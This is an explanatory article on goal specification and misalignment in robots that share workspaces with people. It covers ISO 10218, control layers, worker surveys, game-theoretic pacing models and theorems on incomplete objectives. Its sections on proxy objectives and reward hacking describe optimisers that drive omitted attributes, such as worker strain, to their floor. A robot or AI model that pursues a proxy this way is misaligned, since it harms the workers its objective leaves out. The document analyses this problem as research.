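# Goal specification and misalignment in robots that work alongside people

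## Robots that share a workspace with people, and what directs them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory or warehouse. People choose the instructions and targets that direct its behaviour, such as how fast it moves, how close it comes to a person, and how many parts it delivers in an hour. Goal specification means choosing those targets and expressing them in a form the machine can act on. Misalignment occurs when the machine meets its targets but the outcome is still bad for someone whose interests the targets left out. That person is often the worker beside the robot, who has a stake in the pace of the job and the strain it causes as well as in not getting hurt.

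### From the fence to shared space

The American engineer George Devol filed a patent in 1954 for an arm that stored step-by-step digital commands. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American standards body ANSI, the resulting machine, the Unimate, went on public display in 1961 and had its first practical use in a General Motors die-casting plant. It could handle parts of up to 500 pounds at high speed. An arm like this could not sense people and would keep moving even if someone was in its way, so factories put robots behind fences and kept people out while the machines ran.

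The alternative came out of research that General Motors helped fund. In 1996 Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the cobot, short for collaborative robot. The first cobots had no power of their own, so the worker pushed the load and the machine steered it. Later versions had motors, and the word now covers light, rounded arms that people can safely stand next to in many jobs.

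Engineers today have two main ways to let robots work near people without a fence. Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch a person but caps how hard it can press or strike. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot according to its distance from the person. Both reduce output. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's world association, acknowledges in its summary *How Robots Work Alongside Humans* that cobots do not suit processes with heavy loads or high speeds. It suggests that where people need to step in, a conventional robot with laser scanners, safety mats or locking gates can keep its speed and payload.

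The main international safety standard for these machines is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, while Part 2 covers the finished installation and so mainly concerns the integrator, the firm that combines the arm, gripper, sensors and program into a working cell. The previous editions of both parts dated from 2011, and a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added guidance on collaborative use in 2016. The new editions appeared in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

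The two most relevant changes are that ISO (2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the new Part 2 and stopped using the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that "collaborative" describes a use of a robot, which engineers can design and test, rather than the arm itself. A collaborative application is one in which a person and an industrial robot work in the same space during at least one task. The same arm may be harmless when sorting foam chips and dangerous when carrying a blade. ISO's own example compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

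ISO also shifted the emphasis from the "robot system", meaning the arm with its gripper and sensors, to the "robot application", which also includes the workpieces and the task program. A new program can therefore change the application even if the hardware stays the same. The revision added requirements for cybersecurity and clarified those for functional safety, which concerns how reliably the safety-related controls work. Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes and sets requirements for each.

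The standard counts warehouses as industrial environments. It covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but not the hazards from the platform's movement. It also excludes noise.

### How closely people and robots work together

*A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* (Neves, Duarte and Neto, 2024) distinguishes coexistence, cooperation and collaboration. In coexistence, the person and robot have separate work areas with no barrier between them, and the robot has to stop if the person enters its area. In cooperation, they take turns using the same area and don't need to touch. In collaboration, they work on the same task at the same time, often in physical contact. By the definition above, coexistence counts as a collaborative application only if some task brings the person into the robot's space.

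One job can include all three. Neves and colleagues added a robot arm as a "third hand" to a real assembly task, a section of roller conveyor with ten main parts and six steps. While the worker assembled, the arm brought boxes of screws and small components in the right order, which is cooperation. At other steps the worker guided the arm into place by hand, and it held a component still while the worker drove in the screws, which is collaboration. The job took about seven minutes with the robot and about six without, though these times are rough because the researchers ran only a few trials. Posture improved, especially in the steps where a worker alone has to hold two components and place a screw at once. Whether a manager concludes that the robot improved the job would therefore depend on whether they look at minutes per unit or at strain.

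Sources define the types of collaboration differently. IFR's infographic *Collaborative Robots* uses "sequential collaboration" for taking turns and "cooperation" for simultaneous work on a shared task, which is nearly the reverse of the usage in the conveyor study. When a supplier promises "cooperation", the buyer therefore can't tell from that word alone whether the arm will be moving while the worker's hands are on the part. The infographic's top level, "responsive collaboration", means the robot adapts to the person's movements in real time. IFR places most of today's collaborative applications at the lower levels, coexistence and taking turns.

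The number of such applications is harder to establish than the sales figures suggest. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, reports more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025 and five million in operation. The latest worldwide figure for the share of cobots is for 2024. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,076 installations that year, and Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, a trade-press report of IFR data, put cobots at more than 64,500 of them, or nearly 12%, up from 57,040, or 10.5%, in 2023. Cobots seem to be more popular in North America, where they made up 19.6% of the robots ordered in 2025, though only 10.7% of the value of orders, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026).

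All of these figures count cobots, a type of arm, rather than collaborative applications, which they overcount in some ways and undercount in others. Some cobots work behind fences, and many others do jobs in which nobody interacts with them directly. Conventional robots with external sensors also work alongside people but are not counted as cobots. The figures support little more than the claim that shared workspaces are a growing minority of robot installations.

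### Who sets what the robot does

This section uses an invented workstation, called the example cell, to illustrate the lines of control. A robot arm hands metal housings to one worker, who fastens them. The arm can deliver up to 180 housings an hour, or one every 20 seconds. At 120 an hour, the worker has 30 seconds for each. This hourly rate is called the pace, meaning the rate at which the robot's behaviour requires the worker to act.

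Four layers of control lie between a manager's wish for more housings and the arm's movement. The timescales below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What it determines in the example cell | Who sets it | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management targets | How many housings the cell should finish in a shift | Employer | Shifts to months |
| Task scheduler | When the arm brings the next housing | Integrator builds it, employer enters the rates | Seconds to minutes |
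| Motion planner | The arm's path and speed to the handover point | Manufacturer supplies it, integrator chooses positions and speeds | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Safety controller | Whether the arm must slow down or stop | Manufacturer or sensor supplier provides the functions, integrator sets the limits after a risk assessment | Milliseconds |

Suppose the employer wants 960 housings from an eight-hour shift, ignoring breaks. The scheduler turns this into one delivery every 30 seconds. For each delivery, the motion planner works out a path that brings the arm to the handover point on time. The safety controller is software, separate from the task program, that detects hazards and switches the robot to a safer mode. If the worker leans in too close, the controller slows or halts the arm, regardless of the schedule.

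The safety controller can overrule the other layers, but only on what it measures. If the worker steps into the arm's path and the arm stops for a minute, the cell falls two housings behind. One scheduler might continue at 30-second intervals and finish the shift two housings short. Another might catch up over the next ten minutes by delivering 22 housings instead of 20, which leaves the worker about 27 seconds for each. The safety controller works correctly in both cases, because the arm keeps its distance. Whether the worker has to hurry depends on how the integrator configured the scheduler, perhaps months earlier and without thinking of it as a decision about working conditions.

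The people who make these choices often don't know one another. A small firm that buys a robot seldom has the engineering skills to set it up, and Müller describes integrators as key to adoption and often the bottleneck. The roles in the table can also overlap. ISO notes that a user can be the manufacturer or the integrator too, as when a large company builds its own cells.

ISO's introduction to Part 2 lists manufacturers, integrators and health and safety bodies as the parties that bring about the level of safety. It lists employers in a second group, with employees and trade unions, as parties whom that level of safety can affect. This division is reasonable for hazards, since an employer who buys a finished cell inherits most of its protective design. It is a poor fit for the pace of work, because the employer sets the hourly target, the worker has to keep up with it, and the manufacturer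 may never learn what it is.

### Objective, constraint and policy

Engineers describe what directs a machine with three terms that ordinary speech tends to run together.

An objective is the quantity that engineers build a robot's planner or learning process to maximize or minimize. In the example cell, engineers could choose to maximize housings per hour.

A constraint is a condition that the robot must meet while it pursues the objective, such as "the arm never moves faster than a set speed when the worker is within reach". A hard limit is a constraint that the robot must meet however much doing so reduces output.

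A policy is a rule that links each situation to an action. "If the handover tray is empty, bring the next housing; otherwise wait" is a small but complete policy. An engineer can write a policy by hand, or a learning process can produce one by trying many and keeping those that score well on the objective.

An optimiser searches the policies that satisfy the constraints for the one that scores best on the objective. In the example cell, if the objective is housings per hour and the only constraint is what the arm can physically do, the answer is 180. If the worker must also have at least 30 seconds for each housing, the answer is 120. The optimiser is equally successful in both cases, but the first answer doesn't account for the worker's time because nobody included it in the problem.

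Most robots now at work run fixed programs and do not optimise anything in this sense. For example, a robot might go to one position, close its gripper, go to another position and open it. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes robots that use artificial intelligence to work independently as "becoming more common" and presents generative AI as a shift away from rule-based automation, which implies that rule-based automation is still the norm. The age of the existing stock also suggests this. Some 600,000 of the five million robots in operation were installed in 2025, so nearly nine in ten date from earlier years. Robots that learn their goals from people, or take instructions in ordinary language, are a newer and smaller group.

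A fixed program is a policy with hardly any branches, and it doesn't state an objective. The objective is usually in the schedule and in the targets the schedule is meant to meet. A good way to find it is to ask what starts the next cycle. In the conveyor study, the arm ran its next pre-programmed sequence only after the worker pressed a button, so the worker controlled the pace even though the program was rigid. If a timer replaced the button, whoever set the timer would control the pace, with no change to the arm's movements.

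The same holds for the example cell. A manager who raises the rate in the production software from 120 to 180 housings an hour cuts the worker's time for each housing from 30 seconds to 20, without any change to the arm's own program.

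## How a robot's objective can depart from a worker's interests

Besides the pace of work, a robot can affect a worker's freedom from injury and strain, autonomy, skill, privacy, contact with colleagues and job security. An objective such as housings per hour includes none of these, so whether they are protected depends on luck or on decisions that people make elsewhere.

### What workers have at stake

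Most of the field evidence comes from interviews, but *Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), a report for the EU agency Eurofound, analysed a large survey of workers across the EU. About 3% of them used robots that interact with people in their main job. These workers were more likely than others to report a faster pace (by 11%), more surveillance (8.7%), less autonomy (7%), and a heavier workload and working alone (5% each). The figures are average differences in probability, so they are best read as percentage points. They do not show that robots caused the differences. The analysis controlled for factors including occupation, sector and country, but companies that buy robots may already have been fast-paced and closely supervised. The survey question also asked about digital technologies in general, not about the robot.

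The accounts that Riso and Adascalitei collected at individual workplaces mostly describe robots reducing injury and strain. A Lithuanian factory eliminated injuries from lifting heavy objects, and analysts at a Swedish laboratory had less wrist and shoulder pain once a cobot handled their test tubes. In a French and an Italian warehouse, robots brought the shelves to the workers, who walked much less as a result. But the workers still had to move items repeatedly from shelf to tray, which they said could cause arm pain, especially when they worked fast or handled heavy boxes.

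Other hazards come from how people set up a robot. Amin, Cockburn and colleagues (2022), in *Working safely with collaborative robots*, combined a literature review with 15 interviews for the government of New South Wales. One user had fixed a drill to a robot arm with zip ties and only later realised there would have been no quick way to switch the drill off.

Automation can make the pace of work too fast or too slow for workers. The Lithuanian workers reported a faster pace and tight deadlines after automation raised the production goals, though not all of them minded and some saw it as a challenge. The warehouse operators described a steady pace, and in Italy no more than five shelves could queue at a workstation. At a Finnish medical device factory, workers were frustrated at having to wait for a slow cobot.

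Workers' autonomy depended largely on whether they could decline to use the robot. In the factory and the warehouses, workers had to adjust to the robot's movements and could do little to make it adjust to theirs. The Swedish analysts could choose whether to use their cobot and did not feel constrained by it. A supplier told Amin and colleagues that in manufacturing, senior staff usually program the robot, while operators just switch it on at the start of the shift and off at the end.

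Both warehouse systems recorded how many items workers picked and stowed. Managers said they monitored teams and not individuals, although the systems could have done either. None of the workplaces had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal check of the risks in handling personal data.

The warehouse operators also had less contact with colleagues, because each stood at a separate workstation. For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, Sauppé and Mutlu visited three American plants that owned Baxter, a two-armed cobot with a screen for a face. Operators were used to chatting with one another to pass the time, and they wished the robot could make small talk too, though one liked working beside it on days when they wanted quiet. Only three of the 17 people interviewed were operators, so we can't tell from the study how common these feelings are.

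Riso and Adascalitei found no redundancies at the workplaces they studied, but no pay rises from the higher productivity either. Several of the companies planned to automate further. An integrator told Amin and colleagues about operators who saw the robot as a threat to their livelihood and deleted lines of its program so that it would crash into something.

### Skill, and robots that copy it

Riso and Adascalitei found no evidence that workers had lost skills, and some had gained digital skills. Amin and colleagues were less comfortable because their interviewees were enthusiastic about retraining workers to operate cobots but gave little thought to the craft knowledge that might disappear.

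A more specific worry is that workers who teach a robot by demonstration may be training their own replacement. An operator could take hold of Baxter's arms, move them through a task and have the robot repeat the movements. Its maker, Rethink Robotics, presented it as a kind of apprentice. But an apprentice takes years to learn a trade and doesn't usually learn it in order to replace the master. An operator could teach Baxter, in under an hour, the movements that the employer was paying for. Managers often introduce cobots with a promise that they will assist people and not replace them. If the promise turns out to be false, the worker has been misled and has helped to bring about the loss of their own job.

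One can object that recording a movement does not capture a worker's skill, which includes noticing when a part is slightly off and adjusting, often without being able to say how. At one Danish company, a cobot could not grind the edges of glass plates properly until its programmer had learned from the operator how to do it by hand. The example supports the objection because the skill was hard to capture, but it also supports the worry because the operator's help made capturing it possible. The worry is therefore strongest for jobs that are mainly repeated movement and weaker for jobs that need a lot of judgement. Workers in both kinds of job have good reason to ask what will happen to their jobs before they demonstrate anything.

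### Four ways to lose out

A cobot user told Amin and colleagues that a software update from the manufacturer had reset the robot's calibration points without warning, and the robot then moved in ways the user had not intended. This was a fault, because the robot did not do what anybody wanted. Workers can still suffer from such faults. At the plants with Baxter, each operator had to meet a quota at their workstation, and one described the stress of watching the numbers stop when the robot worked badly.

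Another user's cobot punched through a Perspex screen because it took an unexpected path to its destination. The program probably specified where the arm should end up but not that it should avoid the screen. If so, the cobot followed its instructions, and the mistake was in how the designer specified the goal. A person would have gone around the screen without being told.

In other cases the robot's goal is exactly what the employer intends. Amin and colleagues report that when companies override safety measures to raise productivity, operators feel less comfortable beside the machine. Similarly, the manager in the example cell might set the rate to 180 an hour knowing it will strain the worker. Giving the robot a better understanding of what the manager wants would not help, because it already does what the manager wants.

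A robot can do its job well and still damage relations among the staff. Öborn, Palm and colleagues, in *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*, interviewed 21 people at three Swedish workplaces, including restaurants in an amusement park. The restaurant robots carried food from the kitchen to save staff from heavy lifting and long walks. As a result, staff had less reason to go to the kitchen, where they used to talk to colleagues. One employee, who spent almost ten hours a day alone in a café, said, "I am stuck here all day". But a restaurant manager thought the robots had brought people closer together, and at a laboratory in the study, a robot's arrival got different departments talking.

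The Perspex screen is a clear case of misalignment, since the result was bad for everyone, including the person who wrote the program. The fault is not misalignment, because a misaligned machine must still meet its targets. The overridden safety measures are harder to classify. It seems better to call a machine aligned or misaligned with a particular party, so that a robot that hurries a worker at the manager's request is aligned with the employer and misaligned with the worker. Many people instead call a machine aligned if it does what its operator intends, but by that standard this robot is simply aligned, and the word no longer applies to the conflict that matters most to the worker. The café also meets the definition of misalignment, because the robot's targets left out contact between colleagues, but it is less obvious that the problem lies in the robot.

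### Does a robot that serves the employer serve the worker?

One could argue that a robot aligned with the employer would rarely be misaligned with the worker, because the robot does what the employer wants and the employer must protect workers.

The trouble with the first premise is that a robot follows its specification, which is several people's guess at what the employer wants. In the example cell, the employer may never have thought about how the scheduler catches up after a stop. Employers can call the integrator back to correct a wrong guess, but only for problems they notice. They can see a shortfall in the production figures, but the hurrying that avoids one may not show up anywhere.

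In the EU, the law supports the second premise, that employers ought to protect workers. Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to assess and manage risks to workers' health and safety, and to train, inform and consult them. But this duty covers only some of workers' interests. For example, it does little to guarantee skill or a secure job. Even on health, Riso and Adascalitei found that companies tend to focus on physical safety and overlook psychosocial risks such as stress and isolation. The best reply is that employers still have a duty even if they neglect it, and that the law is starting to address these risks. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, recognises that the risks of working with machines include psychological stress. This is a fair defence of the premise, but it doesn't show that employers do protect workers.

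Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about what the employer wants, and the second is about what the employer ought to do. An employer might want 180 housings an hour and also have a duty to prevent the strain that results. A robot that delivers 180 then gives the employer what it wants but doesn't fulfill that duty. To fix the argument, we would have to add that employers want to do whatever they are obliged to do, and that they build this into the robot's specification.

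A defender could instead make the weaker argument that the workplace as a whole might serve workers even if the robot's objective ignores them, because employers can protect workers by other means, such as breaks or extra staff. There is some evidence for this. Riso and Adascalitei concluded from their case studies that harms came more from organisational factors and management choices than from the technology itself. In an Italian hospital, for instance, staff blamed their heavier workload on managers, who had filled the time saved by a medicine-preparing robot with more demanding tasks, rather than on the robot. But this also counts against the original argument, because if the harms come from managers' choices, a robot that faithfully carries out those choices will carry out the harmful ones too.

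### The conflict as a game

*PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Messeri and colleagues that treats work with a robot as a repeated non-cooperative game. In such a game, each player's result depends on what the other does, but each pursues its own objective and the two cannot make binding agreements. The human's objective is to minimise stress and the robot's is to maximise productivity. The system estimates the state of the collaboration and adjusts the robot's pace accordingly.

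An invented version for the example cell shows why adjusting the pace might make sense. Suppose the robot can offer 120 or 180 housings an hour, and the worker can try to keep up or hold back. Each entry gives the hourly output and the worker's stress on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Worker keeps up | Worker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Robot offers 120 | 120 housings, stress 3 | 100 housings, stress 4 |
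| Robot offers 180 | 180 housings, stress 8 | 110 housings, stress 5 |

If the robot and the worker each choose once, at the same time, choosing 180 gives the robot more output whatever the worker does. The worker's least stressful response to 180 is to hold back. So they end up with 110 housings and a stress of 5, although 120 housings and a stress of 3 would have been better for both.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the robot offers 180 housings in the first hour and the worker keeps up, but then holds back to 110 an hour for the remaining seven hours of the shift. The total is 950 housings, while a steady 120 an hour would have produced 960. So a robot whose objective gives no weight to stress can still do better with the slower pace, but only because the worker can hold back. Someone who fears dismissal for missing a quota might have to keep up at 180 all day. The robot would also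 gain from speeding up in the last hour, when the worker has no time left to respond.

Another solution is for the robot to move first. If it commits to 120, the worker's least stressful response is to keep up, and the result is 120 housings. If it commits to 180, the worker holds back, and the result is 110 housings. A robot that anticipates these responses would choose 120.

Dhar and Saha (2025), in *Synergy Over Spiral*, use this leader-follower structure, known as a Stackelberg game, to model order picking in a warehouse. In each task the robot first chooses a low or high level of help, where high might mean taking over the transport of items. The worker then chooses normal or high effort. In simplified notation, their utilities, the quantities each tries to maximise, are:

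Worker: U = R(e) − C(e, h, T)

Robot: V = R(e) − P, where P applies only if the worker's fatigue exceeds 80

Here e is the worker's effort, h is the robot's help and T is the worker's trust in the robot, from 0 to 1. R is the reward for items picked, C is the harm to the worker from fatigue, and P is a penalty on the robot when the worker's fatigue goes above 80. The worker and the robot benefit equally from items picked, so their objectives differ only over fatigue. Fatigue counts against the worker in every task, but for the robot a fatigue of 79 is no worse than a fatigue of 10. Because P is a penalty and not a hard limit, an optimiser will let fatigue go above 80 if the gain is larger than the penalty.

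Dhar and Saha simulated a shift of 50 tasks under two assumptions about trust. In the first version, trust grew only if the worker's effort matched the robot's level of help. The simulated worker chose normal effort to save energy, so the model counted the robot's help as a failure. Trust fell to zero and the shift produced 50 units. In the second version, trust grew whenever the robot's help reduced the worker's fatigue, regardless of effort. Trust rose to its maximum, the worker chose high effort, and output reached 98 units. Fatigue ended at about 50 in both versions.

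The two versions of the model differ in how human trust works, not in what the robot is built to maximise, so the near doubling of output can't be attributed to a more helpful robot. Dhar and Saha chose the trust rules and the other parameters themselves, and did not test the model on people. They describe the benefits as indicative rather than conclusive. The result shows how much such a model's predictions can depend on an assumption about psychology.

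The next version added a 10% chance of disruption to each task, such as a difficult pick or a serious robot failure. Output dropped back to 50, and fatigue ended at 87.5, above the threshold. In the final version, the robot had to give a high level of help for three tasks after every serious failure. Trust ended at 0.95, compared with 0.60 without this rule, and fatigue ended at 72.5, but output stayed at 50. A manager who looked only at output would see no benefit from the extra help, even though the worker finished the shift less tired.

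### Value alignment and social alignment

Both games have one robot and one worker, so neither can represent what happened in the café, where people lost contact with each other. Some harms of this kind may call for a separate concept, social alignment, which would mean introducing technology in a way that has good effects on how people cooperate. This differs from value alignment, the usual term in AI safety, which means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour fit human values.

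People's surroundings affect how they cooperate. Colleagues can take an open office door as an invitation to come in, because the person inside could have shut it. An open-plan office removes that signal, even if the designer wanted people to talk more. Walking to a restaurant kitchen to fetch food can also give people a chance to talk. A robot's effect on cooperation therefore depends on the layout, staffing and customs around it, and engineers who study only the robot are likely to miss that effect. Several robots can also have a harmful effect together when none of them would alone. Research on value alignment tends to treat people's goals as given, whereas people often work out what they want by dealing with one another.

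The best objection to separating social alignment from value alignment is that people value cooperation itself. If the café staff want contact with colleagues, engineers can add contact to the robot's goals, and social alignment is then just value alignment with a longer list of values. For example, the café could program the robot to leave every third tray for staff to fetch.

This seems right as a matter of definition, since nothing in the idea of value alignment excludes cooperation, but it could lead people to look for the solution in the wrong place. Leaving some trays behind would bring back the walk but not necessarily the conversation, which depends on who is in the kitchen and whether they have time to talk. It would also bring back some of the carrying that the robots were there to remove. Riso and Adascalitei describe simpler remedies, neither of which required changing a robot's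 objective. The French warehouse let operators rotate between the robot workstation and other jobs, and the Italian hospital used rotation to help pharmacy technicians who ran its robot in a remote room without windows.

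## Productivity measures as stand-ins for good work

Employers manage a robot cell using quantities they can count. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed senior staff at nine robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Europe about what they measure when deciding whether to automate. By far the most common answers concerned cost. Some companies also mentioned ergonomics, often because their workforce was ageing. A carmaker said that flexibility had many benefits but was hard to include in a profitability calculation, because nobody agrees on how to define it. Much of what workers have at stake is hard to include for the same reason. The software in the example cell can log every housing, but it does not record whether the job was bearable.

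### Proxies, noise and trade-offs

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what people care about. Units per hour becomes a proxy objective when a scheduler, or a manager adjusting the scheduler, chooses whatever raises it. If it is only posted on a noticeboard, it is just a statistic. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, defines the term similarly for robots that learn, and calls it divergence when the measure indicates success but the thing it stands for is absent.

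Collecting more data can reduce the noise in a measurement, but it does not correct a proxy. If the counter in the example cell sometimes misses a housing and sometimes counts one twice, averaging over more shifts shrinks the error. But even a perfect count would not measure how tired the worker is. The gap between the count and good work can also widen as the optimiser gets better, because it picks changes that raise the count without regard to anything else.

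A deliberate trade-off also differs from a flawed stand-in. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with cars. Fuel cost and collisions both matter in themselves, so with the right weights, giving up some of one for the other can improve the drive overall. Staying in the centre of the lane merely tends to go with good driving, and a car that pursues it too hard will drive worse. One test is whether the person who set the target would change it after learning about its side effects. A manager who speeds up the cell for a week to finish a late order, knowing that this will tire the worker, has made a trade-off. It may be unfair to the worker, but better measurement would not change the manager's mind.

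### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. They describe the state of the world as a list of L attributes and make the following assumptions:

- The person's utility U rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. At the limit, getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another.
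- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective rises with each attribute it covers, but it covers fewer than L of them.
- The robot keeps improving its objective as far as the resource limit allows.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its floor. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the robot has settled but some omitted attribute is still above its floor.
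2. Lower that attribute slightly. This frees some resources.
3. Spend them on raising an attribute that the objective covers.
4. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the robot had not finished after all.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the floor might be quite tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility u, however low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the set of possible states at least that good to be compact. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the floor of an omitted attribute is also low enough, optimising the objective will eventually leave the person below u.

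The proof uses the same swap. It starts with the state that scores best on the robot's objective among those at least as good as u, then lowers the omitted attribute a little more and uses what this frees to raise a covered one. The resulting state scores higher than every state at least as good as u, so it must be worse than u, and so must any state that scores at least as high. A robot that keeps optimising will reach such a state. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete objective that a robot can pursue to the end without this guaranteed loss.

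Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective covers only the first two. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective covers.

### The example cell

Let x be the number of housings per hour, and suppose the worker's strain has a cost of x²/240, measured in housings. The joint worth of an hour's work is then

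W(x) = x − x²/240

| Housings per hour | Seconds for each | Strain cost | Joint worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 90 | 40 | 33.75 | 56.25 |
| 120 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 150 | 24 | 93.75 | 56.25 |
| 180 | 20 | 135 | 45 |

In an invented example where a robot's work rate is x housings an hour, one more housing an hour adds 1 to output and about x/120 to the strain cost. Worth, which is output minus the strain cost, therefore peaks at 120 housings an hour. A robot that maximises x runs at 180, where worth is 45, the same as at 60. Going from 120 to 180 adds 60 to output but 75 to the strain cost. The result depends on strain rising faster than output.

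Noise in the counter does much less damage than maximising the proxy. If a manager aims for 120 but the counter is off by 5%, the cell will run at 114 or 126 and worth will fall by 0.15. Maximising the proxy lowers worth by 15.

Below 120, though, units per hour is a good guide because every increase raises worth. A manager who tried 60, 90 and 120 would see the job improve overall each time and could reasonably conclude that a higher rate is better.

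The cell is a small instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The two attributes are output, x, and the worker's ease, which is the negative of strain. The resource limit is ease + x²/240 ≤ 0, and the objective covers only output. If the arm's speed had no limit, worth would fall to zero at 240 housings an hour and −75 at 300, and would keep falling as output rose.

Step 3 of the proof fails for a real arm because a real arm has a top speed. Once the arm is delivering 180 an hour, exhausting the worker further can't make it faster. The worker's ease therefore doesn't have to fall to its minimum, and the loss stops at 15. A faster arm would raise the possible loss, even with the same objective and worker.

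In a factory, at least some attributes also can't fall as low as the second theorem requires, because workers can slow down, press the stop button or resign. But safety can still fall very low, to the point of permanent injury, and a worker who can't afford to lose the job may not slow down in time to prevent it.

The assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that fits a factory worst is that one person holds all the values, so whoever writes the objective also suffers from what it omits. In a factory, the employer chooses the target but the worker gets the sore shoulder, so the employer may never notice a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave cases involving several people's preferences to future work. Joint worth avoids the problem only by assuming that we can subtract one person's strain from another's output.

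### Two remedies and their limits

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective omits. With the right objective, any gain the robot makes is then also a gain for the person. In the example cell at 60 housings an hour, this would hold the strain cost at 15. If the cell is already well laid out, the robot can't raise output. If a badly placed tray has raised the strain cost to 30, moving the tray would allow about 85 housings an hour at the same strain. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave alone the many things nobody has written down.

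The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. This achieves nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up some of an omitted attribute only when that gets it more of a covered one. Workplace robots can easily violate this assumption. For example, an arm that holds out a part at an awkward height strains the worker's shoulder without producing any more housings.

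They show that an efficient robot's objective should include whichever attribute currently has the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of that attribute divided by the resources it uses. In the example cell, the sensitivity of ease is always 1 and that of output is 120/x, where x is the number of housings made per hour. At 60 an hour, output has a sensitivity of 2, so maximising housings is the right objective for now. At 120 an hour, the two sensitivities are equal and improvement is no longer guaranteed.

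The robot must also change things slowly relative to how often people check. An employer who raises the rate by 10 a week and stops when worth begins to fall would overshoot by at most 10, reducing worth by less than half a housing an hour. But the model applies only if the person sees every attribute at each review. An employer who reviews only the output figures will find nothing wrong at a rate of 180.

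### How four common measures shift work onto people

Software that divides tasks between a person and a robot often minimises cycle time, which is how long it takes to complete one unit, or the total time for the job. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes one system that assigned tasks to minimise total time, and others that also counted the load on the worker's body. Counting that load matters when the worker is faster than the robot. *Multi-criteria Optimization of Workflow-Based Assembly Tasks in Manufacturing* (2023) assumes that the collaborative robot is probably slower, while the worker gets tired, especially from awkward actions. If a lift takes the worker 6 seconds and the robot 9, and nothing else can happen meanwhile, an allocator that considers only time will give every lift to the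 worker.

Designers who include ergonomics may still give cycle time more weight. *Digital Model-Driven Genetic Algorithm for Optimizing Layout and Task Allocation* (2025) weights cycle time at 0.5 and ergonomics at 0.3, because the aim was to maximise throughput.

Robot idle time is the time the robot spends doing nothing. At a handover, whoever arrives first has to wait, and *Optimization of the Waiting Time for H-R Coordination* (2017) assigns separate costs to the person's waiting and the robot's. If only the robot's idle time counts, the best timing is for the robot to arrive late enough that the worker is certain to be there already. Companies can have a real incentive to keep robots from waiting. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that the main value of robots is that they can work without waiting for a human.

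Adding human and robot waiting times together doesn't show who waited. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Collaboration Models for Fluent Operations in Industrial Tasks* (2017), 80 students each built a tower with a robot that used three different methods of timing its actions. One of the two performance measures was the sum of human and robot idle time, which is the same whether the student waits ten seconds or the robot does. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports the two times separately, which at least makes that clear.

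Even then, less human idle time isn't obviously better. Waiting for a slow cobot frustrated the workers at the Finnish factory, but a pause can also be a rest. At 120 housings an hour, if fastening each one takes 20 seconds, the worker in the example cell has 10 seconds free before the next. A scheduler that minimizes idle time will remove those pauses.

Path length is the distance the arm travels. Minimising it puts the handover point close to the robot, so the worker has to reach further. At 120 handovers an hour, moving the point 20 centimetres towards the arm means 960 longer reaches in an eight-hour shift. The shortest path may also pass close to the worker. According to *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), conventional planners minimise path length or travel time without considering how people's movements and safety limits will affect the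 actual travel time. A path that looks quick can therefore cause repeated stops, and the worker may have to make up the lost time.

Making the robot do all the work can also cause problems. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the most physically comfortable handover for the person may require awkward robot arm movements that feel less safe.

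Units per hour leaves out the work of correcting errors. Suppose the arm puts down 180 housings an hour, one in ten of them crooked, and the worker needs 5 seconds to straighten each crooked one. This adds 90 seconds of work to every hour, but the count doesn't change unless the worker falls behind. Something similar happened to the Baxter operators, who still had quotas to meet when the robot worked badly.

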